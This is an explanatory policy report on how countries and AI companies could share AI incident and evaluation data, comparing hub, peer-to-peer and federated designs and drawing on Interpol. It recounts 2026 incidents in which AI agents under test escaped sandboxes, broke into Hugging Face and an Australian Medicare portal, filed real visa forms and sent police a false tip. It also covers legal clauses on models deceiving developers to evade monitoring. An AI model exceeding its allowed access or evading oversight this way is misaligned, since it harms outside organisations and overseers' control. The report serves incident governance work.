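# Hub and peer-to-peer designs for sharing AI incident and evaluation data between countries

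## What is shared, who holds it, and how the parties can be connected

Incident data are records of what went wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and evaluation data are records of what tests show those systems can do. The companies that develop the systems hold most of these records. Others are held by AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People in many countries use the same few models, so a fault that one company finds may be important to a foreign government or competitor without access to the company's files.

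Companies and countries can share AI incident and evaluation records in two basic ways, through a hub or peer to peer. A hub is a central body that receives records from many parties and decides what to pass on to whom. In peer-to-peer exchange, the parties send records directly to one another. Police forces, airlines and computer security teams built both kinds of system long before AI companies needed them, and many systems combine the two.

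*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national policy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets. Yet *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts incident reporting and cross-border exercises among the weaker parts of current readiness.

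### Four kinds of record

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits set for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Legal definitions are narrower and differ between jurisdictions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act ties a "serious incident" to harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law, SB 53, also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. New York has adopted California's wording. A company may therefore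 have to report an event in California but not report the same event in the EU, and a hub that collects reports from both places starts with two sets of records that do not match.

A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself, using software tools) might find a working password for an outside server during a test that ends before the agent logs in. In other fields, near misses are far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm, and an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar ratio, partly because the field has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues found.

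A control incident is an incident in which an AI agent, without instruction, breaks its operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition follows *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. The guidance excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, because the attacker then instructed it. Unlike ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system, control incidents originate in an AI system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case at the AI company Anthropic, in which a model under test had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete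 visa applications there in May and August 2026.

Evaluation data are the test questions, methods, logs and results that show what a model can do or how it behaves, such as the logs of a test of whether a model can break into a company's network. Such logs can also become incident data. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation, and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anyone writing separate rules for evaluation data and incident data has to decide which rules cover logs like these.

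### Why the holders keep records back

Trade secrets are one reason incident records are hard to share. A useful record of an agent's failure includes its tools, its safeguards and its chain of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem), and a competitor could learn from all of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) singles out the chain of thought as something organisations cannot easily share. The same logs may also hold users' private conversations, and privacy rules can forbid a company from even keeping those.

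Liability also discourages reporting, because the party writing an incident report may have to pay for the failure it describes. Wei and Heim find legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the most common reasons for not reporting; in one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Some firms respond by writing less down. A near miss gives nobody a loss to sue over, but if an accident follows, a file full of near-miss reports is good evidence that the company already knew about a weakness.

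Records can also help people do harm. A reader can use a report of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, to repeat it, and developers cannot always patch a model the way they patch ordinary software. Test questions about pathogens or hacking carry a similar risk, and they lose their value as a test if a developer trains a model on them.

National security adds another kind of barrier. Evaluation results can reveal what a country's models could do in an attack and which defences failed against them, so governments classify some of these results. The 2014 draft of NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* says that recipients struggle to use classified material, that clearances are slow and expensive to obtain, and that many firms employ foreign nationals who cannot get them. The draft was describing sharing within one country, and the clearance problem is worse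 between countries because nearly every recipient is a foreign national.

As a result, incident data is scattered across separate files. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says regulators under the EU's AI Act compile data across companies. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a later and closer reading of the rules, finds that eight of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI, that none requires anyone to combine reports across providers, and that even the EU's procedure covers only one provider at a time. Public databases run by civil society do combine cases, but Wei and Heim judge that they often lack the detail that safety work needs. If three companies' models fail in the same way, the evidence may be in three places and nobody may ever compare it.

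### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, runs an exchange among its members. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one.

Information sharing, as the Forum uses the term, happens continuously and in every direction among companies, researchers and governments, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a set threshold. Information then goes one way, typically from a company to a public authority, and usually because it is legally required. Incident response means containing an incident and repairing the damage while it unfolds. The company's own staff lead it, and the direction of the information depends on who else the incident affects.

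Incident reporting already works partly like a hub, with many parties sending reports to one authority. A full hub would also send information back, but the authority may have no duty to do so. Responding to an incident tends to require direct contact between the parties involved. If a company's agent has gained access to someone else's server, the company should call the server's owner rather than rely on a central office to send out a bulletin the following week.

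The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties, so it wants the activities kept separate. It would leave near misses mainly to voluntary channels. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, instead proposes mandatory near-miss reporting, arguing that the existing rules did not reveal that year's failures. The Forum's members would bear the new duty, which is a reason to discount their preference, but their point about incentives has support elsewhere. Wei and Heim find that near-miss schemes in other industries tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. GovAI partly addresses this concern by proposing trials of safe harbours, which are legal promises that, within stated limits, authorities will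 not use a report against the party that made it.

### Four ways to connect the parties

A hypothetical case can illustrate each design. A lab in Japan finds that an agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was being tested, through a flaw in testing software that labs in five other countries also use.

With a hub, the lab sends its log to the central body. Staff there check it, compare it with what other members have sent, remove the lab's name and any detail that would help an attacker, and send a warning to the members concerned. Other members see only the edited version. The members sign an agreement that governs this filtering, though the lab can also cut passages before it sends the log. A lab can withhold its own log, and the hub can refuse to pass on anyone's. According to NIST, the drawbacks are that a backlog, breakdown or break-in at the hub affects every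 member, membership fees may keep some parties out, and a store of secrets attracts attackers. The advantage is that the hub's staff can notice when several labs report the same flaw. Some hubs do much less. For example, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which Wei and Heim describe, takes reports of anything from ecological damage to railway accidents and sends each to the right agency.

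In peer-to-peer exchange, the Japanese lab chooses which other labs to tell and sends them all or part of the log. The recipients know who sent it. Only the sender filters what they receive, and no single party or breakdown can stop the others from sharing. *ISAO 300-1 Introduction to Information Sharing* (2016), American guidance for groups that exchange cyber threat data, describes the difference from a hub as the absence of a "gatekeeper". It recommends the peer-to-peer design particularly for small groups and for groups whose members trust some participants more than others. The drawback is that if the Japanese lab has no dealings with one of the five other countries, the lab there stays exposed. Each recipient also has to do its own checking and comparing, and several may receive the same warning many times.

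Originator control is the rule that the party that supplied a record keeps the right to decide who may see and use it. Once the supplier has sent a copy to a hub or a peer, it depends on the recipient's promise to follow this rule, which it has few means of enforcing in a foreign country.

A federated query avoids the problem by leaving each log with its owner. The parties first agree on a common format and on which questions members may ask. For example, a member could ask how many times since January an agent has reached an outside network through a given piece of software. Each member searches its own files and returns a count, and a coordinator adds the counts and circulates the total. Only the owner sees the raw records, and it controls what it shares because it can refuse a question or stop answering altogether. The coordinator can stop the whole exercise, though members could replace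 it fairly easily if it holds no records.

The coordinator sees each member's answer unless the members use cryptography that reveals only the sum. In a small group, even the sum can reveal individual answers. With two labs, for example, each can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. A more serious weakness is that somebody has to think of the question. The Japanese lab knows about the flaw, but a query will not reveal it until another party suspects something. The answers must also be comparable, which is doubtful given the clash of definitions. Wei and Heim use "federated" for a remedy to this, a single reporting standard that governments, companies and non-profits each apply in their own systems.

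The remaining design is a network of national hubs. The lab reports to a Japanese body, which sees the raw log, decides what may leave the country, and sends an edited version to its counterparts abroad. Each counterpart then decides which of its own labs to warn, so a record can be stopped at either stage. A national hub can block records from entering or leaving its own country, but the other countries can keep sharing if their hubs deal with each other directly. If all the hubs exchange records through one central office, that office can block sharing between all of them, as any central hub can.

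NIST describes such a hierarchy inside the US government, where a response team acts as a hub for the offices below it and reports as an ordinary member to the body above. According to Wei and Heim, the International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national incident reporting system before it can join the international one. This lets each country filter out purely local matters. For AI, the same requirement would also leave gaps, because many governments have no reporting duty on which to build a national system. Several hubs also don't automatically form a network. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and the fragmentation makes the data hard to combine.

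Parties can mix these designs. NIST suggests that an organisation might send technical warning signs straight to its peers, for speed, and fuller reports to a hub for analysis. Members then have to pay for and run two systems.

### Counting the agreements

The usual argument for a hub is that it needs fewer agreements. A complete peer-to-peer network of *n* parties needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, one for each pair, while a hub needs *n*, one for each member. Six labs and ten AI institutes would therefore need 120 agreements between themselves, or 16 with a hub. A seventeenth party would add 16 agreements without a hub and one with it. NIST writes that the cost of managing peer connections can grow "exponentially". The number of pairs actually grows with the square of the membership, which is slower but still a problem for large networks.

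Counting all 120 pairs overstates the hub's advantage, because not every pair needs to communicate. Of those pairs, 15 link two labs, 45 link two institutes and 60 link a lab to an institute. If the ten institutes are in ten different countries, and each of the six labs deals only with the other labs and its home institute, the total falls to 15 + 45 + 6 = 66. If the institutes act as national hubs and the labs do not deal with each other, it falls to 45 + 6 = 51. One contract can also cover many pairs, so there may be few documents even where there are many relationships to manage.

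The agreements also differ in difficulty. Two labs that already trust each other can settle terms for one type of record fairly easily. For a hub, all 16 parties have to agree on where it sits, whose courts can order it to hand over files, who pays for it and who may read what. This gives the most cautious member a lot of bargaining power. The hub connects nobody until the parties sign, and getting 16 signatures on one difficult agreement may well take longer than concluding 66 easy ones.

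### What the network does not settle

A network's design determines the path a record takes but leaves most other decisions open. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and identified seven choices that the designers of any scheme have to make.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm |
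| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outside parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, exposure to that hazard, a near miss, or harm |
| Duty | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, or fully anonymous |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, an audit, or regulatory action |

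Nearly all of these can be combined with either a hub or a peer-to-peer network. A hub can collect compulsory or voluntary reports, and a national hub can be a regulator with the power to punish or an institute without it. Whether the hub can punish may matter more to a lab deciding whether to report than the shape of the network does. Wei and Heim find that bodies without regulatory powers can win more trust from reporters, and that few schemes pursue both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reporting. A good design also doesn't guarantee participation. NASA runs a confidential reporting hub for aviation that other industries admire, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined the similar hub it runs for railways.

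Two of the choices depend on how the parties are connected. A party that wants to warn its competitors without revealing its name needs an intermediary to remove the name. Compulsory reports generally go to a government agency or another central body, because a legal duty has little effect unless somebody checks who has complied.

### Three tests

A supplier will first ask who else can read the raw record, what they may do with it, and what happens to them if they break the rules. Removing names alone may not keep the record confidential, because there are so few leading labs that a description of the model or the test may be enough to identify its owner.

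A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system. A hub is one if the parties could not warn each other the day after losing it. It can go down because of a cyberattack, but also because its only funder withdraws or a court freezes its files.

Capture is control of a shared body by one member, funder, government or industry for its own ends. Appointments, funding and the location of the servers can show whether it is a risk. Wei and Heim note that the US aviation regulator's close working relationship with airlines helped its voluntary schemes, but that a similar relationship between a regulator and AI companies might raise concerns about capture. Peer-to-peer exchange has no central body to capture, but a lab with unusually valuable records can still decide who receives them and ask for something in return.

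Fixing one weakness can make another worse. For example, copying a hub's files to three countries protects against the loss of any one site, but it also gives an intruder, or a government with a court order, three places to try to obtain them.

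## How news of the 2026 AI agent incidents reached governments

In 2026, AI agents under test acted against outside organisations on several occasions, and their developers had to decide whom to tell. Four of these control incidents are documented well enough to show who informed whom, and when. Hugging Face itself detected the intruding agent. The Australian government, the US State Department and the Philadelphia police learned of the incidents affecting them from the developer, in some cases months later.

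### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team found the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face's staff had already begun containing the intruder when the two teams made contact. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*, and OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later.

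| Date (2026) | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible, and says it has warned a software supplier about a flaw |
| 28 July | OpenAI says the models also used four accounts on other services, and that it is notifying service owners directly |
| 31 July | Thailand's computer emergency team passes on OpenAI's public statements |
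| By 18 September | OpenAI has notified EU authorities, and California officials have said the breach fell below their reporting threshold |
| 14 October | The European Commission reveals that it has asked OpenAI for more information |

Other AI companies had an interest in the details because they run similar tests. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were publicly demanding those details. If rival executives had to ask through the press, they were probably not learning enough through private channels. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. OpenAI later published the report and let outside researchers investigate.

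Public statements were also useful to governments that had no direct contact with the company involved. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed OpenAI's disclosure that the incident had affected more outside services than the company first reported. A public statement can reach every country at once, but it contains only what the company is willing to make public.

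Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had sent the companies requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Euronews story. The Anthropic request concerned a separate case, in which a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

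### The Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the agency's statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

In November an Australian minister presented parliament with almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build an unusually exact timeline. The table below extends that timeline with later events.

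| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security weakness |
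| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it at the United Nations in New York |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises publicly |

Albanese gave the date of the breach as 18 June (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026), which is the same moment in American time.

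News of the agent's break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out only because the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to review earlier training and evaluation runs (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). OpenAI then kept the finding to itself for another 29 days. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government, where the email reporting the break-in went unopened for almost 36 hours and an agency then spent several days checking the claim.

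The message was easy to underestimate because it described a "security vulnerability" and arrived in an inbox meant for the public, although it did state that an OpenAI model had exploited the vulnerability and offered a briefing. Once senior officials knew, some of their staff worried that OpenAI, which held the evidence and could publish at any time, would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

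The same review found activity at three more Australian bodies: a crime statistics office in New South Wales, the health department in Victoria, and a national health statistics institute. Much of what the agents retrieved there was, or may have been, already public. Still, OpenAI had to inform federal and state organisations in one foreign country, each with its own security staff.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company should have handled its response better. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports a more specific admission, that OpenAI should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. OpenAI had shared preliminary findings in the Hugging Face case in July, after Hugging Face had told the public about the break-in.

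### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

The State Department's website received one of Anthropic's unintended visa applications in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when the matter came to light, and it said the incident never compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

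In July, another Anthropic model under test, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, and it left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

| Stage | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
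| Model acts | May and August | July |
| Anthropic notices | By early October | Late September |
| Affected body hears from Anthropic | By 10 October | Early October |
| White House hears | By 9 October | By 9 October |
| Public hears | 9 October | 9 October |

Hoefer writes that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed anything. The police could hardly have discovered on their own that a model had sent the tip, because an anonymous tip from a model looks like any other.

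Anthropic did not name the organisations because some of them had asked it not to. An agency whose website accepted forms from a runaway agent has its own reasons to keep quiet, though discussions of confidentiality usually focus on the developer's secrets. Reporters soon named both organisations.

Anthropic could brief the White House and contact each agency about these two incidents without crossing a border, and the White House responded almost immediately. OpenAI either had no comparable contact in Canberra or did not use one.

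### The reporting laws

None of the laws in the table below would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the portal. Each requires reports to the government that passed it. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
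| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services for the 15-day reports; for the 24-hour ones, an authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | New York State |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | Illinois |

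The EU AI Act's deadline for reporting incidents is vague, so the EU's Code of Practice sets specific ones. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the Act. Those who sign have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers only since August 2026.

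California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet their mandatory threshold, as GovAI reports, and the wording of SB 53 makes this unsurprising. A critical safety incident under that law is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
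- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, the one case in which nobody needs to have been harmed.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, so only the clause on deception could have applied. Officials would have needed to show that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition. New York and Illinois will therefore receive reports sooner than California does, but probably about the same few events.

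OpenAI did tell EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, though it's unclear whether it was obliged to. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the EU AI Act, since it caused none of the kinds of harm that the Act lists. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act does cover this breach, but warns that the reporting duty may not cover future ones. The Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. So the different outcomes in the EU and California don't prove that the EU has the lower reporting threshold, since OpenAI may have been more cautious with a regulator that was about to gain enforcement powers.

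A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in informal contact with the company. When the definition of a reportable incident is this unclear, the developer first decides what counts, and the regulator may have to find out about the rest by other means.

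Shorter deadlines would have only partly helped Australia. If a duty to inform the affected country had started on 12 August, when OpenAI had the incident on file, a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August and a 72-hour limit on 15 August. Services Australia would then have received its email two to four weeks earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the almost eight weeks that passed before OpenAI found the breach. A shorter deadline also would not have helped Anthropic discover the false tip in Philadelphia sooner, and Anthropic reported that tip fairly soon after noticing it.

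### The federal channel in Washington

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out. The White House has tried to fill this gap. In late September, it signed an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia that commits the companies to layers of controls and audits. On 4 October, President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI).

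The task force made its first demand within days. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the demand to Anthropic's reports of incidents involving government systems. AI companies were to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and cooperate with law enforcement, which the task force called "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well comply, but without a statute they have no fixed threshold for reporting and no promise about how officials will use the information.

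A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The demand for reports came before there was a procedure for making them. Giving the work to a defence official could also make foreign governments wonder how much of the information he collects they will see.

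The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents. The last three of its ten voluntary practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. Listing these separately makes sense because in Australia the affected agency, the national government and the public all needed the news, and each learned it at a different time. The guidance also opens channels for companies to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

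Its definition of a control incident is much broader than the trigger in the state laws. An agent's uninstructed actions must be "significant" to count, but they need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. The examples include unauthorised contact with outside parties, and all four cases appear to meet the definition.

However, the agencies have not described the trigger consistently. The NSA (2026) said in a press release that control incidents involve actions "with real-world impacts", a condition that is not in the guidance. If a company's agent tampered only with internal monitoring, that would be an incident under the guidance but arguably not under the press release. The task force is interested in a wider range of events, including jailbreaks, which the guidance leaves out.

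Parts of this system are unfinished. The guidance lists severity scores as an area for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about a meeting that drew more than 400 participants, has a similar list that includes incident information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

### GovAI's proposals and the problem of lawsuits

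GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends seven improvements to the state and EU rules. Two are the compulsory near-miss reports and the trials of safe harbours. The other five address weaknesses evident in the four cases.

Kara would extend reporting to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover all four incidents. Kara would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach, but the examination was voluntary and limited in scope, and it left important questions unanswered.

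A third recommendation is more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. These would have helped the public in the five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the Philadelphia police for much longer. The brief also recommends that regulators specify what data developers must preserve. OpenAI discovered the June breach in August only because it still had records of its old runs. A company that deletes such records after a month would have missed the breach.

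Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and somebody would follow up on the fixes and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. Only this proposal would take a regulator beyond collecting reports and closer to being a full hub. None of the seven proposals includes regulators passing reports to their counterparts abroad.

One objection to candid reports is that they can be used in lawsuits. Hoefer points out that the details that help prevent the next incident, such as what the engineers knew at the time, also help plaintiffs and prosecutors. Bot Mutiny's list of events involving OpenAI's agents already includes a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face. But Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is difficult to show when an AI system acted by itself.

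Australia's experience gives companies another reason to be cautious about reporting to governments. OpenAI's email to Services Australia reached journalists, and the government later published its own correspondence about the case at a senator's request. A developer that reports to a government must therefore consider that parliament and the press may see the report, as well as how it could be used in court. Kara's safe harbours would limit what an authority may do with a report, much like aviation's protections for people who report their own mistakes. Separate confidentiality rules would be needed to keep the report from the press.

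Delay did not protect OpenAI from criticism, much of which was about the late notice. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company apologised publicly and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to apologise again before a parliamentary committee. A lawyer who advises a company to say nothing until the investigation is complete is considering the risks of speaking early, but probably overlooking the harm that delay can do to the company.

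### What public catalogues can see

Anyone in any country can consult a public catalogue of AI incidents without a membership agreement. The AI Incident Database groups published reports under numbered incidents. One entry links five reports about a consultancy that allegedly included invented citations in its work for the Australian government. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news coverage.

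Both catalogues depend on somebody publishing first. Neither could have listed the Medicare breach in July or August, because no one outside OpenAI knew about it then, and for most of that time no one inside did either. They also leave out nearly all near misses, which rarely make the news. The number of reports attached to an entry measures press attention, so it is a poor guide to how serious an incident was. Catalogues are more useful for finding earlier cases once an incident is public, or for checking whether a company's official report left something out.

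### Several national hubs without a link

By the end of 2026, the AI Office in Brussels, a state office in California and federal agencies in Washington were collecting incident reports or preparing to do so, with New York and Illinois about to join them. Each has its own definitions and deadlines. They have no settled arrangement for sending reports to one another across national borders. The US-China alert proposal and Singapore's reporting pilot address this gap in different ways.

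For now, the developers themselves link the hubs. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face incident and Australia about the Medicare incident, and in both cases it chose when to report, whom to tell and how much to say. This resembles peer-to-peer exchange, except that the parties had agreed on nothing beforehand, including whom to contact. It also makes the developer a single point of failure for news of its own mistakes. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

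Linking the governments would not have fixed the delay in the Medicare case, because OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days and no foreign regulator could have passed on information it did not have. The remaining nine days have a simpler remedy, which is a published list of national contact points, staffed around the clock, that every developer knows to use. Australia's AI Safety Institute would have been a natural contact point, but it learned of the breach no sooner than the prime minister's office did.

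A link between governments would be more useful for comparing cases. The EU's AI Office has asked questions about one set of incidents, the White House has been briefed on a second, and the Australian government has OpenAI's account of a third, so no government can check whether the same weakness in testing contributed to several of them. Australia's government has said it wants dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. If that includes a duty to report incidents, OpenAI will have to notify one more authority, but Australia still won't see what the EU and the US receive.

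## Interpol: a central body whose members keep control of their data

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, gives police forces in its 196 member countries a secure channel for reaching one another. It shares information between them and issues alerts, as the human rights group Freedom for Eurasia explains, but it makes no arrests itself. A country can send the same request through Interpol's central office or directly to other countries, so hub and peer-to-peer exchange can be compared within one organisation.

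### The network and its data rules

Interpol is, in effect, a network of national hubs joined by one central office. Every member has a national central bureau, typically a division of its national police, which handles the country's dealings with Interpol. The bureaus communicate over a secure network, I-24/7. The General Secretariat, Interpol's permanent staff in Lyon, France, manages the network and hosts shared databases, which according to Interpol include fingerprints, DNA profiles and facial images. Bureaus can search these databases directly and authorise other public agencies in their countries to do so.

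Originator control is routine in this network. INTERPOL's *Rules on the Processing of Data*, in force since 2012, provide that bureaus "retain, at all times, control over the processing of their data", though they never describe the supplying country as the owner of a record. A bureau can close all its records to a particular country, or only the record of one person or object. The restriction is itself confidential. If a country's search matches a record it may not see, the Secretariat can forward the search to the bureau that closed the record, which can then decide whether to contact the searching country. An AI lab might like the same arrangement, because it could hide a log from its rivals and still learn that one of them was investigating the same flaw.

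The supplier keeps control of a record after other countries have read it. A bureau that wants to forward a record to a third country must first check with the supplier that no restriction applies. If a bureau wants to download records in bulk, the suppliers have 15 days to object. The bureau must update its copy weekly and delete it within six months. When a new country joins, existing members have 45 days to refuse it access to their data.

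The Secretariat cannot overrule a supplier, even in an emergency. If a closed record could prevent an imminent threat to people or property, the Secretariat sets a deadline for the supplier to object and opens the record only if the supplier does not. As with originator control elsewhere, the supplier's control is weakest over copies that other countries keep in their own police computers.

The one large exception to members' control of their data is the notice, an alert that Interpol publishes to all members at a country's request. The country has to let every other bureau, including those of its rivals, read the data in the notice.

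### One request, two routes

Suppose a court in Peru issues a warrant for a man accused of a large fraud, and the police believe he has fled to Spain or Italy. Peru's bureau can ask Interpol for a red notice, which is a request for police worldwide to find someone and detain them, or restrict their movements, so that they can be extradited. Each country decides under its own law what to do about a red notice, which is not an international arrest warrant.

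The request must identify the man, summarise the facts, give the charge and refer to a valid warrant. The offence must normally be a serious ordinary crime with a maximum sentence of at least two years. The Notices and Diffusions Task Force, a team of lawyers, police officers and other specialists, then reviews the request. According to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*, the team uses software to flag risks and considers political circumstances, such as a recent change of power in the requesting country. It also looks for signs that the person is a refugee or an activist, and can ask other bureaus for information. Other countries cannot see the request until the team approves it. The Secretariat then publishes the notice to all members.

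Peru could instead send a diffusion, a standard request that goes directly from one bureau to the countries it selects. Spain and Italy would immediately receive it by email, with a warning that Interpol had not finished its legal review. The diffusion becomes searchable in Interpol's databases only after approval. If the task force rejects it, the Secretariat tells both countries and asks them to update their own files, but the Spanish police may already have acted on it.

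The diffusion is therefore faster because it doesn't wait for the review, and Peru chooses who reads it. A bureau must use a diffusion if its request doesn't qualify for a notice, and the Secretariat may suggest one when there is too little information for a notice. The ban on political cases applies to both.

Bureaus can also send each other ordinary messages over I-24/7, including requests for someone's arrest. The figures in the table come from *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by Charlie Magri and Ted Bromund, two specialists in Interpol's law.

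| | Red notice | Diffusion seeking an arrest | Direct message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | All members | Countries the sender selects | Countries the sender selects |
| Interpol's review | Before other countries see it | Usually after they receive it | None, unless Interpol is copied in or learns of a possible breach |
| Entry in Interpol's databases | Yes | Yes, searchable once approved | Only with the sender's consent, which copying in the Secretariat implies |
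| Volume | 27,525 notices of all types in 2025 | 30,015 diffusions of all types in 2025 | Tens of millions a year |

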